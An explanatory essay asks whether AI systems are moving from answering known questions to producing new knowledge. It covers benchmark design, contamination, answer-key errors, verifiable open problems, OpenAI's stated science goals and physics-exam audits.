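# Is AI moving from answering known questions to producing new knowledge, and how can that be tested?

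## What it means to answer a known question and to find something new

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have tested systems on questions whose answers people already knew. Since 2025, AI systems have also settled questions that specialists had not resolved, mostly in mathematics. An ordinary exam cannot measure that ability, however hard it is, because the examiner needs to know the answers beforehand.

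### How an ordinary benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardized tests. People write the questions and an answer key. A program, a person or another AI system marks the answers against the key, and the score is the share of correct answers. Benchmark developers usually also give the questions to people, whose result serves as a baseline for interpreting the score. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, PhD holders from other fields scored about 34% even with unrestricted web access, while specialists scored 65–74%.

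The method comes from machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces it to one trick: split the data in two, let developers do anything they like with one part, the training data, and rank their models by how well they do on the other.

An answer key limits what a test can show. A perfect score means that the system agrees with the people who wrote the key. If they made a mistake and the system did not, the system loses a mark. Abram raises this problem for tests that ask a system to reproduce published papers. Some of these papers contain errors, and a system that finds the error and gets the right result fails the item.

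Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, was used for some years to test new techniques. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that current methods reach about 99.87% on it. That is about 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so a system that makes 11 may be better or may have scored higher by chance.

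Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data or search results. It undoes the split between training data and test data. Language models learn from a large share of the public web, so developers struggle to guarantee that they have held back the test data. A model that can search the web may also find the answer during the test. Abram argues that excluding everything written after a certain date does not fully solve this, because a paper's content also spreads through forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks. Examiners can use only very recent papers, but then a change in scores from one month to another may reflect only a change in what scientists published.

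A system that finds an answer in a paper is useful to a scientist who needs it, but finding the answer doesn't show an examiner whether the system could have worked it out. Abram sees a difficulty with testing on either known or unsolved problems. The system may already have seen the answers to known problems, and unsolved problems may have no reference answer to mark against.

### Four meanings of "new"

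Unsolved problems bring in the word "new", which people use for at least four things. An answer can be new to the system, meaning that the system worked it out and did not recall it or look it up. It can be absent from the system's training data. It can be absent from the published record, that is, from every paper, book and preprint. And it can be unknown to anyone. Each condition is roughly stricter than the one before it. (Only roughly: a system can train on a text, retain nothing useful from it, and later have to derive the result afresh.)

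One experiment in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) was meant to test whether a model could derive a research result it had never seen. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI picked a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper concerns how large the steps can be if the function's successive values are to trace a convex curve, one on which no drop is larger than the drop before it. The limit depends on L, a measure of how fast the function's slope can change. The paper's first version proved that every step size up to 1/L works and that no guarantee can extend beyond 1.75/L. A second version closed the gap by proving that every step size up to 1.75/L works.

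Bubeck gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. After about 17 minutes, the model returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof, found no web search in the model's reasoning, and saw that the argument differed from the one in the second version. So the result was very probably new to the system and absent from its training data. But it added nothing to the published record, which already contained a stronger result.

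In a second case from the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. After a series of faulty arguments, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer online nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof of its half was exactly the same as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question afresh, it cited Alon's paper. The proof had been new only to Guruswami and Gopalan, which is a fifth meaning of "new" and probably the one that most often misleads.

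It is hard to show that a result has never been published, because nobody has read the whole literature. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom started the list after finding it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. When an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems from the list, Bloom objected, in remarks that Slashdot quoted, that "open" there meant only that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bubeck and colleagues describe one such solution, which appeared in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper and rested on earlier work in German. Even a published review of the paper had overlooked the comment.

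Bloom, Terence Tao and others have since begun to post reports of searches in which a language model found no published solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate". A failed search makes it less likely that an earlier solution exists, but cannot rule one out.

An unpublished answer may still be known to somebody. Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents (AI systems that work through many steps with tools such as web search) that proposes scientific hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had spent years studying how the same mobile stretches of DNA, which carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance between bacteria, turn up in very different species. Their laboratory work showed that these stretches take tails from many kinds of phage, the viruses that infect bacteria, and so reach a wider range of hosts. Before publishing this,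 the team put the question to Co-Scientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that within two days the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the laboratory's finding. Penadés asked Google whether it had seen the unpublished research, and Google replied that it had not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

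On that evidence, the hypothesis was new to the system and appeared in neither its training data nor the published record, but Penadés and Costa already knew it. The group had also reported in 2023 that this family of DNA elements takes tails from phages, and Penadés has said that the system combined pieces that had all been published separately. Scientists do much of their work by combining existing pieces, so this objection is milder than it may sound, though it does suggest that the last step was short.

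The team had deliberately chosen a question it had already answered, so that it could check the AI's answer against its own unpublished finding. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that a new answer could have taken years to validate. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) speak of decades in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*.

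An answer can be new to everyone and still not be worth having. For example, the product of two random forty-digit numbers has almost certainly never been calculated, but nobody needs it. This is one reason arguments about AI discovery focus on open problems, which are questions that specialists have posed and that nobody, as far as anyone can tell, has answered.

### Finding an answer and checking it

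Some open problems have answers that anyone can check, even though no one knew them before. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by hand means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the twenty-fourth prime, 89, works. Checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. As the numbers grow, the work of finding the factors by any known method grows far faster than the work of multiplying them.

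In 1991 the security company RSA published a list of very large numbers of this kind as a challenge (Hall, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). One of them, RSA-896, has 270 digits. Its two 135-digit factors, given in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), were found on September 19, 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

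A laptop can prove the result in well under a second by multiplying the two factors in full. A reader can check the first and last digits on paper, though this doesn't prove that the middle digits are right. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product, 449,391, ends in 391, as does RSA-896. The factors begin with 6366 and 6472, and 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20, which matches the 4120 at the start of RSA-896.

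One division shows whether a number is a factor, no matter who found it or how. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) dates the engineer Eric Lu's factoring of the smaller RSA-260 to sixteen days before Weis's result. Accounts of how he did it differ. Lu posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260" and said he had used paper and pencil. Hall thought that AI had apparently played no part, while *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) credits GPUs and AI agents.

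A verifier is a program that checks a proposed answer without containing the answer. With a verifier, examiners don't need an answer key, so Abram recommends building tests from problems that are "hard to solve but easy to verify".

Most mathematical results are proofs, which can take specialists months to read. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof that compiles establishes the theorem exactly as it is written in the code, given the axioms used there. People still have to judge whether the code matches the question they had in mind, and whether the result is new or interesting.

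No check of this sort exists for a proposed cause of a disease. In the Co-Scientist paper, Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, is caused by a chemical change in the nuclear pore complex, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. They offer it only as an illustration and warn readers not to treat it as a lead on treatment. Even if it were true, biologists would need to find out whether the change occurs in patients' nerve cells, whether it comes before the damage, and whether preventing it also prevents the disease. Each experiment would be slow, and most would not rule out every rival explanation. The same paper reports a much simpler laboratory test, in which three of five drugs chosen from the system's suggestions reduced the survival of leukaemia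 cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues stress that even a strong result of that kind does not guarantee that a drug will work in patients.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This difference affects how discoveries are made as well as how they are evaluated. When checking is this easy, a system can generate an enormous number of bad guesses and keep the one that passes, but otherwise somebody has to decide which few guesses deserve an experiment.

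### Where thought and computation are enough

The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering is working with OpenAI and the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories to develop *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a public registry of open problems. The atlas is an attempt to map how much of science could advance without new experiments, and it divides scientific problems into three regimes.

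Regime A is pure reasoning. The data and theory already contain the answer, but nobody has had the time or the idea to extract it. The answer might be an overlooked mechanism or a conjecture that follows from known results. Regime B is search over a trusted model. Scientists have equations or simulations they can rely on, and the hard part is finding a good design among a vast number of combinations. Regime C covers problems that need new measurements, either because the existing data fit more than one answer or because the models are not trustworthy enough. The Atlas accepts problems from A and B but not from C, whose problems an earlier page by the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering described as "waiting on the world". Each entry must also state a question, the form an answer would take, and a way to verify it.

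The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering hypothesizes that a meaningful fraction of important problems lies in regimes A and B, but so far there is little to test this with. In late August 2026, the institute's *The Atlas* listed four problems, all in theoretical physics. The border between the regimes is also hard to draw in advance, because often the only way to learn that the existing evidence was sufficient is to find the answer in it. The bacterial puzzle falls on both sides of that border. Co-Scientist reached its hypothesis without a new experiment, which looks like pure reasoning, but only the laboratory's measurements could show that the hypothesis was correct. Without them, it would have been the first in a list of several plausible ideas.

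Have the people who build AI systems actually changed their aim from answering known questions to finding new things, or have they mainly changed how they describe it? And what can a test show when nobody knows the answers? Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 open problems, with no answer key, for systems to prove or disprove in Lean. Lean can check the proofs, but most of science has no comparable way to check answers.

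## What AI developers say they are aiming for

AI developers talked about making discoveries long before their systems had made many. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has for years described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Then in 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, created a team to pursue this goal and set dated targets for it.

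A company's own documents are decent evidence of its aims, but they don't reliably show what its systems can do. They are more useful when compared with the company's hiring, its spending and the results it chooses to advertise.

### Why human knowledge might be a ceiling

David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton made an early and unusually full argument for the aim of producing new knowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Language models learn first from text that people wrote and then, in many cases, from people's ratings of their answers. Silver and Sutton think both impose a limit. Imitating human text can make a system competent at many things, but a theorem that nobody has thought of is not in the text. And if an expert rates how promising a proposed experiment looks, but nobody runs it, the system can't learn that an idea the expert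 dislikes would have worked.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, calls for AI systems that learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. One example it gives is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more, using the proof checker to determine which ones worked.

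The point about ratings seems stronger than the point about text. A system can use methods learned from people to reach results that people don't have. Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA combined pieces that had already been published. Human text may still limit the kinds of ideas a system tries, but that claim is weaker and harder to test. Learning from consequences also depends on quick feedback, which a proof checker provides but most laboratory experiments don't.

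Developers have combined the two approaches. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) credits part of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to training that rewards outcomes a program can verify, such as working code or a correct final answer. This is roughly what Silver and Sutton mean by learning from consequences, although rewarding a correct final answer usually requires that somebody already knew it.

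### OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil (2025), then OpenAI's chief product officer, announced OpenAI for Science in a series of posts on September 2, 2025. Its goal was to build "the next great scientific instrument", a platform that accelerates discovery. Weil planned to hire a small group of academics who were world-class in their fields, already convinced about AI, and good at communicating science. The last requirement suggests that he expected them to persuade other scientists.

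The examples in the posts were weak evidence of new knowledge. The first was GPT-5 Pro's gradient-descent proof, which fell short of an already published result. Another came from Derya Unutmaz, a biomedical researcher who gave GPT-5 measurements of nearly 1,300 metabolites (small molecules that the body makes or processes) from 150 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome and 100 healthy people. Unutmaz reported that the model reproduced almost all of his team's conclusions and found several things the team had missed. But the team had already published a paper on these patients, and the model's further suggestions came with a list of experiments still to do.

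OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), a collection of case studies, followed in November. Weil later said that most of the scientists in it had approached OpenAI first. That makes it less likely that OpenAI persuaded them to give these accounts, but it also means they had something to report, so the collection can't show how often such attempts fail.

Accelerating science is a different aim from having AI make discoveries. A tool that finds a forgotten paper accelerates science without producing new knowledge. Weil drew this distinction in January 2026, after he and other senior people at OpenAI had deleted their posts about Erdős problems whose answers GPT-5 had only looked up. According to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, he told MIT Technology Review that models were not yet ready to make a groundbreaking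 discovery, and that accelerating science did not require "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". In the same interview he placed the models "at the frontier of human abilities" and cited their scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. GPT-4 had scored 39% and GPT-5.2 scored 92%, against about 70% for human experts, but every question on the exam has a known answer.

Weil has also described the mission as doing the next 25 years of scientific research in five. It is hard to say what would count as failure, because there is no agreed unit of scientific progress.

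OpenAI's January 2026 report is more specific, at least about mathematics. OpenAI thought GPT-5.2 could often make discoveries that combine known methods, and it saw modest examples of discoveries that apply the tools of one field to another. It thought the models of the time could not invent an entirely new kind of mathematics, as Newton did with calculus. OpenAI sells these models and had little to gain from admitting this limit, so the admission is more credible than the praise around it. But it applies to GPT-5.2, and nine months later OpenAI reported much stronger results.

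The report also profiles three users of OpenAI's models. Two of them, the mathematician Ernest Ryu and the physicist Alex Lupsasca, had since joined OpenAI, and the third is a biotechnology company that worked with OpenAI on a protein model. Lupsasca tested GPT-5 Pro on an equation about black holes. He had recently derived the equation's hidden symmetries, so he could check the model's answer, and it found the same symmetries after about 18 minutes. Of the two researchers, only Ryu sought a new result, on an open problem about a standard technique for speeding up optimization. He worked with ChatGPT for three evenings, correcting its errors and abandoning dead ends, until it produced the step that made a proof possible.

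By October 2026, OpenAI's wording had become bolder. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it introduced a batch of results on open problems and wrote that it wanted the work "to push the frontier of human knowledge". Three weeks later, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its new manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups that would turn them into understanding. The later description is more careful, since a correct proof that nobody has understood adds less to human knowledge than one that mathematicians can use.

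In January, Weil would not claim groundbreaking discoveries, but in October, once the company had results to show, it spoke of the frontier of knowledge. The company may have been describing what its models had turned out to do, which would explain this sequence at least as well as a change of course would.

The team's founder, Weil, led it only briefly before leaving OpenAI on April 17, 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) describes his departure as one of several while OpenAI reorganized its products. The day before he left, the company launched GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, and told reporters that it would help scientists work faster without replacing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). By October, OpenAI's main science page, *Accelerating scientific discovery*, presented models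 and tools but did not name the team.

The work continued without the name. In November OpenAI started a science blog, and *Our new blog for science* called faster discovery one of the most impactful ways to pursue the company's mission. What happened to the team is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI lost interest.

Weil's claims grew after he left OpenAI. The page for his June 2026 interview with the investment firm a16z, *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (Weil, 2026), credits him with explaining why models are beginning to solve problems beyond existing human knowledge. By October he had raised $215 million for a company based on a related idea. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $865 million. The company plans an automated laboratory in the United States for drug chemistry that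 companies now outsource to China. Weil had a financial reason to be optimistic in public, but investing in physical experiments would also make sense if ideas were becoming easier to produce and measurements were not.

### A target with a date

OpenAI has set dates for its goals in automating AI research, so they can be checked. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A writer for The Information remarked on how specific the dates were.

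On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had met its first goal, an AI "intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target, defined the term and measured the result itself, partly by using an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. It also published figures that make the achievement look more modest. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

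None of this contradicts the claim, because human interns also need help and don't usually set a laboratory's priorities. But carrying out a task someone else has specified is only part of producing new knowledge. Anthropic's February research roundup (2026) similarly argues that future tests of AI will have to measure whether a system can work out which problems are worth tackling. OpenAI says people still choose the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

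OpenAI's goal for 2028 is a system that advances deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) under human supervision. This is narrower than it sounds, because an automated AI researcher would mainly produce knowledge about how to build AI, which OpenAI could use to improve its next models. Progress in medicine or physics might follow, but the goal doesn't require it. The goal will be a better test of OpenAI's claims if someone outside the company agrees beforehand on what would count as meeting it.

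### People, money and government

OpenAI recruited working scientists, as Weil had said it would, though Ryu joined the team that makes synthetic training data and works on improving the models' mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, reports that Weng returned in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Such hires are clearer evidence of an aim to automate research than of an interest in science at large.

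Spending is harder to interpret. In the livestream that set the research targets, OpenAI also laid out plans for about $1.4 trillion of computing. Research Information's *OpenAI launches free ChatGPT programme for 100,000 researchers* reports that the company has committed more than $250 million to outside scientific research by 2027, roughly a five-thousandth as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the computers that run a chatbot can also train and run a model that proves theorems, and the two sums cover different periods. Still, the outside research money is so small for OpenAI that it reveals little about the company's priorities.

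In November 2026, OpenAI expanded the program to as many as 200,000 researchers, as described in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. The free access gives researchers a useful tool, but it also has a commercial side, because their universities may later pay OpenAI for it.

The US government has adopted similar language. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy, which leads it, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The program is meant to give scientists in national laboratories and universities access to frontier AI, the most capable models. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the department in December 2025, with fusion research among the possible applications. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) says that frontier AI could help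 compress decades of scientific progress into years.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission shows that interest in AI for science extends beyond the companies that sell AI. But the mission's goal of doubling productivity is again about speeding up research. The department could reach it with systems that write code, run simulations and search the literature, even if people still had all the ideas.

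OpenAI ends its January report by asking the same government for a national allocation of frontier AI for researchers, comparable to telescope time, and for federal support for chips, energy and data centers. OpenAI would be an obvious supplier of the AI and would benefit from the federal support. These may be good policies, but OpenAI would have had a reason to publish an enthusiastic report about AI and science whether its models were making discoveries or only saving scientists time.

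### What the companies sell and what they advertise

Research is a small part of how people use ChatGPT. The January report counts about 1.3 million weekly users who discuss advanced science and mathematics, out of more than 800 million users, or fewer than one in 600. They sent nearly 8.4 million such messages a week, up from 5.7 million a year earlier. Even these users mostly wanted help with tasks that support discovery, such as debugging code, cleaning data, checking derivations and finding references, and they sent coding messages nearly 12 times as often as typical users. Inside OpenAI's research organization, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent work in January 2026. These figures measure use, not revenue, and a drug company may pay far more than a student. But giving the product away to 200,000 researchers would make little sense if OpenAI depended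 on them for its income.

OpenAI's announcements also mix new research results with everyday and practical work. The company described GPT-5.6 Sol as stronger in coding, science and cybersecurity. Of six items it listed from October 26 to November 6, 2026, one presented new results in mathematics, computer science and physics. The others included benchmarks of everyday laboratory work and of household tasks such as finding childcare, and a piece on engineering design.

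OpenAI also still advertises exam scores. The January report lists a perfect score for GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, along with its GPQA results. It also reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems. By October, OpenAI's science page listed a score of 98% on the same tier for GPT-6 Astra, in the same sentence as the open problems the model had helped to solve.

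The best evidence of a change in practice, and not only in wording, is how OpenAI tests its models, because that testing takes effort that a press release doesn't require. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI reports that it evaluates models on open research problems while developing them. After one of its models had disproved a geometry conjecture of Erdős, the company measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computation, as it might have done with an exam question.

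Even so, OpenAI may be using new tests as much because the old ones have become too easy as because of any change in its aims. A score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 leaves little room for improvement, so OpenAI would have needed harder problems anyway.

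## Exams with known answers and why they are running out

Much of the argument about how far AI has come rests on three exams: GPQA in science, Humanity's Last Exam across academic subjects, and FrontierMath in mathematics. Specialists wrote all three to be hard, and the first systems tested on them did badly. The best systems now have almost no room left to improve on GPQA and FrontierMath. Their scores on Humanity's Last Exam are lower, but physicists who reviewed its physics questions found that much of the shortfall came from faulty questions and wrong answers in the key.

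### How the hard exams fell

GPQA came out at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years, which is unusually long for a benchmark. Several experts reviewed each question and tried answering each other's questions, so the developers could show that physicists, for instance, struggled with the chemistry. OpenAI's models rose from 39% to 92%. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, said on the group's podcast in May 2026 that systems had not really saturated GPQA until the winter of 2025. He recalled that some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks stopped being difficult for AI as soon as OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering).

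The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because models had passed 90% on the popular general exams, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In September 2024 they invited specialists everywhere to submit their hardest questions. systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* lists prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the final 2,500 questions. One question, which appears in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone.

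The organizers also tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney article. An online account, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), lists first scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, but these are hard to interpret because the organizers had already removed the questions such models could answer. Scores still rose quickly. In February 2025 OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, reached 26%, according to McKenna's *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

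FrontierMath is narrower and easier to mark. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer, such as a large integer or a matrix, that a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing. The system can run code while it works. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point or nothing. The original set had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 especially hard ones in Tier 4, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

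In November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of FrontierMath. The best score then rose to 24% with OpenAI's o3 and to 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts.

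The 2% and the 94% come from different versions of the exam. When FrontierMath launched, a second review of a random sample had suggested that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI planned to have people check the flags, and a month later it released a second version. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original set.

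If all those errors had changed the answer, a perfect system would have scored only about 58% on the old version. Some presumably made no difference, so the real ceiling was higher. But Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that in October 2025, when models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, Burnham estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within their reach. Errors in the answer key probably explain part of that apparent limit.

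Errors in the answer key can't explain the rise in scores. More than half of the original problems needed no correction, and 2024 models failed nearly all of those too.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI owned 300 of its problems and could see all of their statements and most of their solutions, so its models' scores deserve some suspicion. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led when Epoch AI published the corrected version. OpenAI's access is exclusive, so it can't explain Anthropic's result.

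### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. A perfect system then scores about 95%.

If a system is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent of the key's, the system is right and the key wrong on 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of the questions. The key is right and the system wrong on 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. So when exactly one of them is right, the system is right in 4.9 cases out of 6.8, or about 72% of the time. An examiner who trusts the key marks the system wrong in all of these cases and gives it a score of about 93%.

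The same key does much less harm when the system is weak. If the system is right only half the time, it is right and the key wrong on 2.5% of questions, while the reverse is true on 47.5%, so the key is right in 95% of these disagreements. Mistakes in the key account for most of them only once the system makes fewer errors than the people who wrote the key.

Assuming that the expert and the system make errors independently is too simple, because a tricky question can mislead both. If both make the same mistake, the system's wrong answer counts as correct.

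Removing questions that AI models answer correctly, as the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam did, also tends to concentrate the errors. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model can solve 80% of the other 950. Screening removes 760 of those sound questions but almost none of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gets the right answer to a bad question is marked wrong. About 240 questions are left, including the bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. This effect may help explain the errors in the real exam, where the research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

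*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far. Physicists, most of them at Yale, reviewed questions in their own subfields from six physics exams and decided whether each apparent model error was a real one. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed 98 questions where GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt. The question or its reference answer was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made the mistake in only 8.

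In one grading error, on an exam called PHYBench, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the grading program compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model zero.

The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the audit.

| Exam | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
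|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the audit shortened the exam. The model had about 95 correct answers out of 202 questions before the audit and about 91 out of 116 after it. The physicists also examined only questions that the model had failed, so they could not catch any on which the model and the answer key shared a mistake. The corrected score is therefore probably a little too high.

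CMT-Benchmark, an exam on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, gives cleaner evidence. The physicists reviewed every question, regardless of how the model had answered, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The score still rose by 26 points. The jump on CritPt is harder to judge because its official answers are secret and the auditors had to derive their own. On the 56 questions they reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% against the auditors' answers before they repaired any questions. That is far above 32.3%, but the Yale auditors could not compare the two answer keys to see where they differ.

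### Fifty calculations that nobody had published

Old exams can leak into training data, and one remedy is to commission new questions. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues tested models on 57 new physics problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* and found the research-level ones "mostly unsolved". Twenty months later, the result on another set of research problems was very different.

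Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked theoretical physicists for the hardest problems they could think of. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors took an unpublished calculation from their notes, but more often they changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers. They supplied 50 problems, and the organizers kept even those that AI could solve because they wanted a fair sample of such work.

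One problem is to calculate the Page time of a black hole in four dimensions, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper had done this for a similar system in five dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, rewrite its equations for one dimension fewer, and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations are hard to handle. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the paper, needed about a day to adapt his own calculation. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

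With web access and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access, both got 46. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature, since many of the problems depend on formulas from papers that the models could not look up.

Astra's score was lower at first because the organizers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the physicists who had contributed the problems, each disputed answer turned out to be correct, and the human solution contained a subtle error. This is the 72% calculation in practice, and here the system was right in every disagreement but one. The exception was a problem that no agent solved, which asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve and depends on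 a somewhat loose reading of its own terms.

The exact score is somewhat uncertain because Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition, and some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. A difference of a few marks would hardly change the overall conclusion, though. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring fields considerably longer.

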